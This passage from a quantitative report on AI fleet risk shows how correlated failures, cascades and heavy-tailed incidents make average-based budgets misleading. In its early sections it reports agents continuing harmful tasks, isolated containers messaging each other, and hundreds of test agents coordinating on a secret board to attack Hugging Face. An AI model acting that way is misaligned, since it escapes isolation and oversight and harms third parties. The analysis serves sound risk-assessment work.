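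Nobody has measured b for a real fleet of AI agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured one factor in it, how readily an agent continues harmful work that another has begun. It tested four model set-ups on 20 scenarios. When given ordinary tasks, the agents carried out a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of cases. When they inherited a half-finished harmful task from a model modified to misbehave, and were told only to continue, they carried out a prohibited action in 40% to 95% of cases. That was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they received the same harmful request directly.

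In the simplest version of their model, the branching ratio b is the number of agents that a compromised agent hands work to before it is stopped, multiplied by the probability that each recipient adopts the harmful behaviour. For illustration, suppose there is one handover, and the adoption probability is equally likely to be 0.40 or 0.95. The expected number of failures, including the initial one, is 1.7 at the lower probability and 20 at the higher. The mean of these is 10.8, whereas using the average probability gives only 3.1. Wu and colleagues caution that b can't be read directly from a benchmark like theirs, because the initial harm was synthetic and they didn't measure how often agents contact each other or recover.

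The researchers found that agents assigned to separate tasks can sometimes reach each other. In one widely used coding set-up, two supposedly separate containers joined the same default network, and they passed three messages from one container to the other. Other set-ups blocked such communication.

A real incident suggests that such contact can matter. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work independently on a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu and colleagues point out that some agents may have reached the board through common instructions or independent discovery rather than by hearing of it from each other. The incident shows large-scale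 coordination, but a branching ratio can't be calculated from these counts.

Errors can also shrink as they pass between agents. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports 500 experiments in which language models revised one another's answers in sequence. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first model to 0.272 at the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. These models were revising answers to factual questions, so the result may not carry over to agents that inherit an unsafe plan. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) proposes using tests of individual agents to predict how strongly errors spread in a team, which might eventually allow designs to be compared before deployment.

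### The contagion threshold

The formula 1/(1 − b) holds only when b is below 1, because at b = 1 the series no longer has a finite sum. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use a standard result on random networks to describe what happens below and above that threshold. In their model, each agent has links to c others on average, and a compromise spreads across each link with probability q, so b = cq.

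Below b = 1, one initial failure affects a number of agents that stays bounded however large the fleet is. Above it, there is some chance of an outbreak that reaches a fixed share S of the whole fleet, where S is the positive solution of

S = 1 − e^(−bS)

The equation follows from the chance that an agent escapes the outbreak. When the outbreak has reached a share S of the fleet, an agent has on average bS links through which the compromise would reach it. The probability that it has no such link is e^(−bS), so this is the share of the fleet that escapes.

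The probability that a single random failure starts a large outbreak is also S, so the expected share affected is S × S. For the fleet of a million deployments, this gives roughly the following numbers.

| Branching ratio b | Share affected in a large outbreak | Expected failures from one initial failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | no large outbreak | 10 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 31,000 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 340,000 |
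| 2 | 80% | 630,000 |
| 3 | 94% | 880,000 |
| 4 | 98% | 960,000 |

If b is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, the expected number of failures is about 15,500. At the average b of exactly 1, the expected number for a fleet of this size is at most in the hundreds, so an operator who used the average would underestimate failures by a very large factor. Well above the threshold, using the average overestimates failures instead. If b is equally likely to be 2 or 4, the expected number is about 800,000, compared with 880,000 at the average of 3. Most of the fleet already fails at b = 2, so a higher b can't add many more failures.

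Nagaraj and Lee conclude that splitting the fleet into ten isolated segments limits an outbreak that begins in one segment to a tenth of its former size, although an attacker who starts one in every segment can still reach the same total. They also find that when agents can both pass on technical compromises and persuade each other to misbehave, the branching ratios of the two channels add, under conditions they specify. If each channel has a ratio of 0.6, each would look safe in a separate audit, but their combined ratio of 1.2 can produce a large outbreak.

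These results are for very large random networks, and Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative. Real fleets have hubs, such as a tool that many agents share. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) compared a simple spread model with errors observed in teams of language-model agents. Errors quickly reached their maximum in highly connected teams and teams with a hub, and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. This supports the idea that spread eventually levels off, but is little help in estimating the threshold for a commercial fleet.

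### Loss of the ability to check

Third, harm can accelerate when people lose the ability to catch AI mistakes. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, presents an economic model of this, in which "cognitive debt" is the stock of work that people have produced with AI and could not reproduce, check or correct by themselves. Exposure, which Meng calls leverage, is the ratio of this debt to people's unaided skill.

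The model assumes that skill fades when people hand their thinking to AI, and that debt compounds unless they practise. AI failures hit many users at once. After every quiet period, people think a crisis is less likely and rely on AI more, which raises the actual risk. The expected crisis loss is the probability of a crisis multiplied by the average amount of bad work beyond society's capacity to check it. Both factors rise with leverage, so the expected loss can accelerate.

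Meng's formal proposition is only that the loss is convex near a "fragility threshold". A simplified version of the formula shows why the convexity is local. Let x be leverage, let the probability of a crisis be 1 − e^(−x), and let the damage in a crisis be zero up to x = 1 and x − 1 beyond it. The gap between expected loss and loss at the mean then depends heavily on the range:

- If x is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the expected loss is 0.43, but the loss at the average of 1 is zero. A mean-based figure misses all of it.
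- If x is equally likely to be 3 or 5, the expected loss is 2.94 and the loss at the average is 2.95. The gap has almost vanished and is slightly negative.

The probability of a crisis has to level off eventually, because it would exceed 1 if it kept accelerating. Meng overlooks this in one of the general conditions, which requires the probability to rise from 0 towards 1 and be convex throughout. Meng also claims in an appendix that the loss is convex everywhere for some parameter values, but the second derivative used in that step has the wrong sign. The local result still holds, because both the probability and the damage are still rising near the threshold.

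The model is purely theoretical, with no parameter estimates. As an empirical starting point, Meng cites a field experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in which those who relied heavily on AI did worse than a control group on problems beyond the AI's abilities. The experiment supports the premise that reliance can backfire, but it doesn't show whether total harm would accelerate as more people relied on AI, which we would need to know to set a risk budget.

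### Losses that add up or level off

For many AI failures, adding up the harm from each one is a sensible first estimate of the total. If customer-service agents at unrelated companies each refund the wrong customer, the hundredth mistake costs about as much as the first. There is no Jensen gap as long as nobody runs out of staff or money.

Losses can also saturate, because there is only so much to lose. Suppose there are 100 databases, and each failure leaks one of them at random. A second leak of the same database does no further harm. After s failures, the expected number of leaked databases is

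100 × (1 − 0.99^s)

The expected loss is 63 databases after 100 failures and 87 after 200. If the fleet is equally likely to have 0 or 200 failures, the expected loss is about 43 databases. The mean-based figure, which assumes the average of 100 failures, is 63, almost one and a half times as high.

Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of failures when operators learn from them. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo began sending its whole fleet updates with more information about outages, so that cars would need less confirmation. A software update like this can improve every car, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. Suppose an operator always finds and fixes a fault after its first 20 failures. If the fault was equally likely to have caused 0 or 200 failures without the fix, the expected number is now 10, but a calculation that starts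 from the average of 100 would give 20.

Learning from failures requires time between them. Waymo's updates came too late for the cars already waiting at dark signals, and a bad software update that disables 200 deployments within a minute leaves no chance to learn from the first 20. Learning also isn't guaranteed when there is time. Meng describes a "false-correction loop" in which people under pressure to keep up their output respond to an AI failure by relying on AI even more, which makes the next crisis at least as severe. This result is also theoretical, and it holds only if the pressure for immediate output outweighs the value of rebuilding skills.

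### Ruin by a single event

Some harms can happen only once. If the first failure is already fatal for a company or a society, later failures add nothing. The relevant figure is the chance of at least one failure, which for n independent episodes, each with failure probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance of at least one ruinous failure is concave in p, the probability of ruin per episode, so a calculation that uses the average of an uncertain p overstates the risk. For example, a new kind of agent might be perfectly safe with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 have a flaw that causes ruin in 1 episode in 1,000. A flawed agent has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 episodes without a failure, so the overall chance of ruin is about 10%.

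A mean-based calculation starts with the average failure probability, 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 per episode. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, which is more than six times the true chance of about 10%. The expected number of failures is 1 in both calculations, provided that the agents keep running after a failure. But in the true distribution, those failures come from a 10% chance of about ten, and if the first is fatal, the other nine don't matter. The mean-based calculation spreads the same expected failures over many more of the possible outcomes.

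The error is small over short periods. Over 100 episodes, the true chance of ruin is 0.95%, and using the average rate gives 1.0%. The error becomes large only when the flawed agent is likely to fail more than once. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the probability that the agent has the flaw drops from 10% to about 4%, which lowers the average rate. An operator who keeps using the old average would then overstate the remaining risk even more.

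Wu and colleagues use the same formula, with p allowed to vary, for the chance that at least one agent in a large group begins to misbehave. They treat independence as a baseline and note that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster. If the expected number of failures stays the same, clustering lowers the chance of at least one failure. The fleet with either 0 or 200 failures has none in half of all years, while a fleet with independent failures and the same average of 100 would practically never have a year without any.

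If a single failure means ruin, the clustered fleet is safer than its average suggests. It is more dangerous than its average suggests if ruin requires 150 failures in the same year, because the fleet then has a 50% chance of ruin every year, even though a year with the average 100 failures is survivable.

### S-shaped losses

Most of the accelerating losses above can't accelerate forever. An outbreak runs out of agents to affect, and a crisis can't be more than certain. If total harm also has a ceiling, the loss curve is S-shaped: convex at first, then concave. An example is

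f(s) = 200s²/(s² + 10,000)

This gives 100 units of harm at 100 failures, as before, but never reaches 200 units. It is convex up to about 58 failures and concave after that, so the Jensen gap can be positive or negative.

| Failures in a year | Average failures | Loss at average exposure | Expected loss | Gap ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 50, equally likely | 25 | 11.8 | 20 | 1.7 |
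| 0 or 200, equally likely | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 in one year out of 40, otherwise 0 | 25 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

In the first row, all the possible years lie on the convex part of the curve, and the mean-based figure is too low. In the second, the bad year lies well into the concave part, and the figure is too high. The figure can also be too high when the average is small, as in the last row, which has the same average as the first. Its failures all fall in one year out of 40, when 1,000 of them do 198 units of harm, not much more than the 160 units from 200 failures.

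## How shared causes keep the gap from averaging out

A curved loss function produces a gap only if the number of failures varies from year to year. That number varies little in a large fleet if failures are independent. A fleet of a million deployments that averages 100 failures a year will have between 70 and 130 in almost every year, and the losses above and below the mean nearly cancel. Shared causes, such as a bad update to a model that many deployments use, make the number vary much more, and a bigger fleet doesn't average that variation out.

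### The gap for N deployments

Near the mean, a parabola approximates any smooth loss function. Write μ for the mean number of failures, f′ for the slope of the loss curve and f″ for the rate at which the slope changes. Then

f(s) ≈ f(μ) + f′(μ)(s − μ) + ½f″(μ)(s − μ)²

Taking the expected value of both sides removes the middle term, as it did for the quadratic loss, and leaves

Jensen gap ≈ ½ × f″(μ) × Var(S)

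For the quadratic loss s²/100, f″ is 0.02 everywhere, so the formula is exact and the gap equals the variance divided by 100. For other functions, the formula can be far off if the number of failures varies over a range where the curve isn't close to a parabola. With the S-shaped loss function above and a year of either 0 or 200 failures, the formula gives a gap of −50 units, while the actual gap is −20.

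The next step is the variance for N deployments. With failures scored as 1 and 0 as before, each deployment's score has a variance of p(1 − p), and two deployments with correlation rho have a covariance of rho × p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of the N variances plus the covariance of every pair, with each pair counted twice:

Var(S) = Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)rho)

If some pairs have higher correlations than others, rho is the average over all pairs. For a purely quadratic loss, the gap ratio is E[S²]/E[S]², which equals 1 plus the variance divided by the squared mean:

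Gap ratio = 1 + ((1 − p)/(pN)) × (1 + (N − 1)rho)

With p at 1 in 10,000, this gives the following ratios.

| Deployments | Average failures | rho = 0 | rho = 0.0001 | rho = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 102 |
| 1 million | 100 | 1.01 | 2.0 | 101 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 1.0001 | 2.0 | 101 |

If failures are independent, the gap shrinks as the fleet grows, because the mean number of failures grows in proportion to N and the standard deviation only with its square root. If failures have a fixed positive correlation rho, the ratio of expected loss to the mean-based estimate settles near 1 + rho/p, so in a large fleet the gap is negligible only if rho is far below p. When p is 1 in 10,000, a correlation of 1 in a million makes the expected loss about 1% higher than the mean-based estimate, and a correlation of 1 in 100 makes it about 100 times as high.

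A correlation of 0.0001 between deployments is enough to roughly double the expected loss. If one deployment has failed this year, the chance that another particular one has also failed is about 2 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. This doubles the chance of each pair of failures, and pairs account for nearly all of the quadratic loss. The fleet that has either 0 or 200 failures, each equally likely, has a correlation just under 0.0001, which is too small to notice by testing two of its deployments side by side.

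Making each deployment more reliable can raise the ratio of expected loss to loss at average exposure. Suppose the operator of the million deployments cuts p to 1 in 100,000 and rho stays at 0.0001. The expected loss falls from about 201 units to 11, but the loss at average exposure falls from 100 units to 1. The mean-based figure was too low by a factor of 2 and is now too low by a factor of 11.

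Someone who knows only the average can't say much about the expected loss. If exactly 100 deployments fail every year, the gap ratio is 1. If all million fail together once in 10,000 years, the average is still 100 and the ratio is 10,000. (The quadratic is hardly credible for a year in which everything fails, but the range remains very wide under any loss function that accelerates over most of the scale.)

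### One fault that hits 5,000 deployments

Suppose the fleet averages 50 independent failures a year and also has a 1% chance each year of a shared fault that makes 5,000 deployments fail at once. The shared fault adds an average of 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 failures a year, so the overall mean is still 100 and the loss at the mean is still 100 units.

The variance is about 50 from the independent failures plus 5,000² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 247,500 from the shared fault. The expected loss is therefore

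(100² + 247,550)/100 ≈ 2,576 units

and the gap ratio is about 25.8. The average correlation between two deployments is only 0.0025.

In 99 years out of 100, the operator sees about 50 failures and 25 units of harm, a quarter of the mean-based figure. In the remaining year, the shared fault occurs and the harm is about 255,000 units. The operator has a 90% chance of going ten years without the shared fault, and the budget will look too generous throughout.

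The gap doesn't depend on the loss being quadratic. Suppose the public can absorb up to 1,000 failures a year without lasting harm, and each failure beyond that does one unit of harm. The loss at the mean of 100 failures is zero. But in a year with the shared fault, which has a probability of 0.01, there are about 5,050 failures, 4,050 of them above the threshold. The expected loss is therefore 0.01 × 4,050 = 40.5 units, all of which a mean-based budget leaves out.

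The approximation with f″ also gives zero here, because the loss curve is flat around 100 failures. It is also inaccurate for smooth curves when the bad outcome is rare and far from the mean. For a cubic loss of s³/10,000, which is also 100 units at the mean, it gives a gap of about 7,400 units, but the true gap is about 129,000. When rare, large faults are expected, it is better to calculate the loss in each possible year directly.

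A shared fault increases the error in a mean-based budget, and the shape of the loss curve determines whether the budget is too high or too low. If the loss is 10√s, the expected loss in this fleet is about 77 units, so the mean-based figure of 100 is too high. With the S-shaped loss, the expected loss is about 42. The same fault makes a budget understate expected loss by a factor of 25 under one loss function and overstate it by a factor of more than two under another, so correlated failures alone don't show that a budget is too loose.

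### Between fault states and within them

The loss can be worked out state by state because of a property of Jensen gaps that Hu and Wang call the decomposition principle. Divide the possible years into states, here "shared fault" and "no shared fault". The total gap is then the sum of two parts:

- The gap between states. Replace the number of failures in each state by its average for that state, and calculate the Jensen gap of the result.
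- The average gap within states. Calculate the gap in each state separately, and weight it by that state's probability.

The average number of failures is 50 in a year without the fault and 5,050 in a year with it. Under the quadratic loss, the gap between states is

0.99 × 50²/100 + 0.01 × 5,050²/100 − 100 = 2,475 units

Within either state, only the independent failures vary. Their variance is 50, so the gap within states is 0.5 units and the total gap is 2,475.5 units.

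If the fleet grows a hundredfold and the shared fault still hits 0.5% of it, the gap within states falls from 0.5% to 0.005% of the loss at the mean, because independent failures average out across more deployments. The gap between states stays at 24.75 times the loss at the mean, because adding deployments does not average out the shared fault.

The principle holds for any loss function. For the loss that counts only failures above 1,000, the whole gap of 40.5 units lies between states. Hu and Wang also prove a converse for quantities with finitely many possible values. If a measure depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes and splits in this way for every division into two states, it must be a Jensen gap.

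This makes the correction more practical than it looks from the correlation formula. An operator can list the faults that deployments share, estimate how likely each one is and how many deployments it would cause to fail, and ignore the variation within states if the fleet is large. The operator doesn't have to estimate a separate correlation for each of the 500 billion pairs in a fleet of a million, which nobody could do. The weakness of this method is that the estimate leaves out any fault that nobody thought of.

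### Expected shortfall and the floor in a large fleet

The expected loss weights the bad year by its probability. Expected shortfall is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. In the fleet with the shared fault, the worst 1% of years are those in which the fault occurs, so the 1% expected shortfall is about 5,050 failures. In a fleet with the same mean and independent failures, it is about 127. The worst 5% of years also include ordinary years, so the average for the fleet with the fault falls to roughly 1,060 failures.

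Nagaraj and Lee prove that a shared shock puts a floor under this figure that no amount of growth removes. In their model, the harm from deployment k is

harm = aₖ × J + eₖ

J is a shock to the whole fleet that equals M with probability q and zero otherwise. The factor aₖ measures how hard the shock hits deployment k, and averages 1 over the fleet. The last term, eₖ, is deployment k's own harm, which is independent of the others and has mean m.

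As the fleet grows, the deployments' own harms average out to m by the law of large numbers. The harm per deployment approaches m in a year without the shock and m + M in a year with it. Write t for the share of worst years that the expected shortfall covers. If q is no larger than t, all the shock years fall within that share, and

expected shortfall per deployment → m + Mq/t

The expected harm per deployment is m + Mq, which is smaller because t is below 1. Without a shock, both figures approach m.

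The shared-fault example fits if the fault always hits the same 5,000 deployments. Then M is 0.005 failures per deployment, q is 0.01 and m is 0.00005. For the worst 1% of years, the formula gives 0.00505 failures per deployment, or 5,050 per million deployments, compared with an average of 100.

Nagaraj and Lee's floor and the Jensen gap have the same cause, but the theorem doesn't show that a mean-based budget understates expected loss. Total harm in their model is a plain sum, so the mean gives its expected value exactly, and only the bad years are worse than they would be for a large fleet of independent deployments. A Jensen gap requires adding a convex loss. The theorem then explains why the gap survives as the number of deployments grows, since the harm per deployment still switches between m and m + M.

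The result depends on the shock hitting a constant share of the fleet, however large the fleet is, as a universal jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards of every copy of a model) would. A fault in one office's configuration that takes down 5,000 deployments doesn't meet this condition, because it would barely affect the average in a fleet of a billion. The theorem also requires the deployments' own harms to have finite variance, which excludes the heaviest-tailed incidents.

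In the basic model, agents do not affect one another. If each agent instead adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own, the fleet's average harm rises by a factor of 1/(1 − λ). A constant λ of 0.5 therefore doubles both the expected harm and the floor. Without a shared shock, the average still doubles, but a very large fleet's worst years are no worse than its other years. Nagaraj and Lee state that such interaction only amplifies existing risk.

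The result is different if agents follow their peers more closely under stress. Suppose a fleet has about 50 failures in a calm year, when its agents ignore each other, but λ rises to 0.9 in one stressful year out of 100. The fleet then has about 500 failures in that year, even if every agent runs on a different model and no two share a fault. Its average is 54.5 failures a year, while its worst 1% of years average 500.

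### Measured correlations between AI errors

Several research groups have measured how much AI systems' errors overlap. Their results are fairly consistent and show high overlap, but none of them is an estimate of rho for rare, harmful failures.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. For each model they removed the part of its trades that responded to the difference between an asset's price and its true value, and then correlated what was left across the 21 pairs of models. For N models with an average correlation of rho, and a variance of σ² each, the variance of the average leftover trade is

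(1 − rho)σ²/N + rho × σ²

Only the first term vanishes as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimated the second term at 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5. The correlation was higher between more capable models, but this trend is less certain than the reported significance suggests because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and overlap heavily.

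The 0.5 figure doesn't belong in the formula for the fleet, where it would give a gap ratio of about 5,000, because it comes from ordinary trading decisions that the models make all the time, many of which do no harm. In the group's market simulations, adding more AI traders brought prices closer to the true value, except when every trader received the same misleading commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. Adding AI traders then pushed prices further from the true value, and in an all-AI market pricing errors reached five to seven times those in a market of random traders. The shared cause was a common input, and all three model families tested were vulnerable to it.

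The best-known figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed more on their errors.

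This agreement rate is not a failure correlation, though it is often read as one. Suppose two models are each wrong on 1% of questions, independently, and give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. They are both wrong on 1 question in 10,000, and their agreement rate is 100%, but their failure correlation is zero. Two models that always fail on the same questions but choose different wrong answers have a failure correlation of 1 and an agreement rate of zero. A fleet's total harm usually depends more on whether deployments fail together than on whether they fail in the same way, except where one system is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

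Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation is closer to the fleet problem. Each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants, so the average applicant gets 15 rejections however the firms rank them. If the firms rank applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants are rejected by all 20. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%, some 60 times as high with the same average. Some of the increase presumably comes from models correctly agreeing that an applicant doesn't fit the job, rather than from shared error.

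*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured the correlation between agents' failures across 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another, with each agent's result scored by fixed rules. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed, and the correlation was 0.916. Using two different models significantly lowered the association.

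Even this correlation of 0.916 can't be applied to the fleet. The reported figures imply that each agent failed on roughly 40% of tasks. At that failure rate, the same correlation in a large fleet gives a gap ratio of about 2.4, close to the maximum of 2.5. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it would give a ratio above 9,000. Common failures overlap because some tasks are harder than others, and there is no reason to expect rare failures to overlap as much. Some of the joint failures may also come from the handover, since an agent that receives bad work is unlikely to finish well.

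Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the correlation depends partly on how often each agent fails. In their experiments, a difference in failure rates was enough to reverse the apparent order of two set-ups. They also prove that if someone fits the wrong kind of statistical model to joint failures, more data can make the resulting guarantee worse, because the estimate approaches the wrong value. They propose instead measuring how often particular groups of agents succeed together, then calculating the worst reliability consistent with those measurements. For a chain of four agents, increasing the number of such measurements from 10 to 14 raised the guaranteed reliability from about 25% to 41%.

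### CrowdStrike and the insurers

A clear recent example of a shared fault comes from outside AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective update to its software on Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but people had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. Airlines, hospitals and banks that had little else in common had outages on the same morning.

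Suppose a fault with that reach hits 1% of the AI fleet in one year out of 100, and nothing else ever fails. Each deployment then has the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of failing that the calculations here assume. The average is 100 failures a year, but they come as 10,000 failures once a century. Under the quadratic loss, the gap ratio is 100, and the correlation is 0.0099. The last column of the first table therefore corresponds to an event of roughly CrowdStrike's relative size once in a hundred years. Both the frequency and the quadratic loss are assumptions. Repairing millions of machines at once probably costs more per machine than repairing them over several years, but a single outage doesn't show how much more.

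Insurers call this accumulation risk, the risk that one event produces claims from many clients at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of AI deployments, and that three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing these deployments run on. Their examples include a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI reversed about a week later, and a vulnerability that affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce. Security researchers found most of the known flaws of this kind before anyone exploited them at scale, and none had yet caused a major loss.

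Some shared causes of loss aren't technical. Trout and colleagues point out that a single court ruling could expand the liability of every company that uses AI agents, whichever model it uses.

An insurer's total payout is the sum of its claims, so premiums based on the average cover the average payout. Accumulation becomes a problem in a year when claims exceed the money available. If an insurer of the fleet can pay 1,000 claims a year and the shared fault brings 5,050, then 4,050 claims go unpaid. The same calculation as for the loss that counts only failures above 1,000 gives an average of 40.5 unpaid claims a year, even though the insurer looks comfortably funded for its mean of 100 claims.

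Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. Of these threats, they consider only the concentration of model providers a genuinely new limit on insurability. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers might absorb a very large loss at a single client but can't readily price a provider's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

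Insurers' current policies are consistent with that worry. According to Trout and colleagues, the policies exclude large outages at model providers and cap coverage in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk and so has an interest in a larger market. But insurers lose business through exclusions and low limits, so these terms are fairly good evidence that insurers take accumulation seriously, though they don't show how large rho is.

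### How far several providers help

Suppose the fleet is split equally among k providers. Each provider has its own 1% yearly chance of a shared fault, which now takes down 5,000/k deployments. The other 50 failures remain independent, and the average is still 100 failures a year. If the providers' faults are independent of each other, the variance from shared faults falls from 247,500 to 247,500/k.

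The second column of the table below shows the resulting gap ratios under the quadratic loss. The third column shows the ratios when half of each provider's risk comes from a shared cause. Each year, there is a 0.5% chance that this cause hits all providers at once, and each provider has a separate 0.5% chance of a fault of its own.

| Providers | Separate faults only | Half the risk common to all |
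| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26 | 26 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 18 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 15 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 14 |

Fully separate providers help a great deal, and even more if harm starts only above 1,000 failures. In that case, the expected loss falls from 40.5 units with one provider to about 22 with three and 0.3 with ten, because a fault at one of ten providers stays below the threshold. But if half of the risk is common to all providers, the gap ratio never falls below about 13, and most of the available benefit comes from the first few providers.

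The evidence is mixed on which column is closer to reality. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on one leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the other. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a provider. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment, adding a second model helped, but choosing one from a different company made no significant further difference. Whether two models share a provider is therefore a weak guide to whether they make different mistakes.

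Differences in behaviour may be a better guide. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models. It treated two models as more similar the more one's answers to open-ended questions helped to compress the other's, which happens when they write in similar patterns. It then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong, and corrected the result for chance. A score of zero means no more overlap than chance. The score roughly halved, from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs kept some overlap. This score isn't rho either, but its drop is why the table uses one half.

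Software tests support this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment where a majority vote over three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as independence would predict. Using several versions can't protect against an error in the specification they all follow.

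*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) notes that agents on different models can also share a prompt template, a source of evidence and much of their training data. Its model of three voting agents shows that even a few shared failures can make the system fail much more often. Suppose each agent fails 1% of the time and the system fails when at least two agents fail. If the agents are independent, the system fails about 3 times in 10,000. If a tenth of each agent's failures come from a cause that defeats all three, it fails about 12 times in 10,000, and most of those failures come from the shared cause.

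All of these studies concern mistakes in answering questions or completing tasks. Other faults are probably much closer to independent across providers. An outage, a stolen credential or a bad update at one company doesn't directly affect another company's models, unless both run on the same cloud. Trout and colleagues say that most developers of AI applications keep a backup with a second provider, which should turn many outages into brief interruptions, but the backup works only if the second provider can handle everyone who switches to it at once. The case for using several providers is therefore much stronger for an operator worried about outages than for one worried about persuasive false information that reaches every agent.

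Adding providers raises the chance of catastrophe if a provider-wide fault at any one of them could do irreversible damage by itself, for example because every provider's agents have access to the same critical system. If each provider has a 1% yearly chance of such a fault, the chance of at least one rises from 1% with one provider to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, with ten independent providers. Using ten providers makes sense if a fault at any one of them does a tenth of the damage or less.

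## How heavy-tailed incident sizes enlarge the gap

So far every failure has been the same size, and only the number of failures could vary. Real incidents also vary widely in size, from an agent deleting a test file to one wiping a company's customer records. If the largest incidents are thousands of times the size of typical ones, the yearly total can vary widely even when failures are independent and their number hardly changes. A convex loss function turns that variation into a Jensen gap, as it does with the variation from shared faults.

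From here on, exposure means the total size of a year's incidents, measured in whatever unit determines the harm, such as dollars stolen or accounts exposed. The loss function applies to that total.

### Heavy tails and the tail index

A distribution has a heavy tail if very large events are common enough to dominate averages. The usual model is a power law, in which the chance that an incident exceeds a large size x is proportional to x^(−α). The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. Incidents ten times as large are a hundred times as rare at an index of 2, but only ten times as rare at an index of 1.

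The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution, which follows the formula exactly from some minimum size upwards. With a minimum size of 1,

P(X > x) = x^(−α) for x ≥ 1

The largest 1% of incidents account for about 5% of the total size if α is 3, and about 22% if α is 1.5.

When the tail index α is 1 or below, the mean incident size is infinite. At exactly 1, incidents of size 1 to 10 add as much to the mean as those of size 10 to 100, those of size 100 to 1,000, and so on without end. Even simple random quantities can have infinite means. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) give the example of 1 divided by a random number between 0 and 1.

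One heavy-tailed kind of incident is enough to make incident sizes across the whole fleet heavy-tailed. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives the general rule that mixing power-law quantities with thin-tailed ones produces a power law, whatever the proportions. Even if nearly all of an operator's incidents are trivial, the tail may still be heavy.

### Convex losses make the tail heavier

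Suppose an incident of size x does x^b units of harm. The harm exceeds y exactly when the size exceeds y^(1/b), so

P(X^b > y) = P(X > y^(1/b)) = y^(−α/b)

The harm therefore follows a power law too, with a tail index of α/b. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) proves the same rule for the wider class of distributions that follow a power law only at large sizes. Squaring the size, for example, halves the index. Because a finite mean requires an index above 1, the expected harm is infinite whenever α is at most b.

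A mean-based budget can therefore appear acceptable even when the expected loss is infinite. With α at 1.5, the average incident has size 3, but the squared sizes have a tail index of 0.75, so their mean is infinite.

For the quadratic loss, the gap ratio of a single incident takes only a few steps. The mean of a Pareto distribution with minimum size 1 is α/(α − 1). The squared size is also Pareto with minimum 1, but its index is α/2, so its mean is α/(α − 2). Dividing this by the square of the first mean gives

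Gap ratio = (α − 1)²/(α(α − 2))

| Tail index | Average size | Loss at average size | Expected loss | Gap ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 2.5 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 2.1 | 1.91 | 3.64 | 21 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | infinite | infinite |

The average size hardly moves between the last two rows, so someone watching only the average would not notice the difference.

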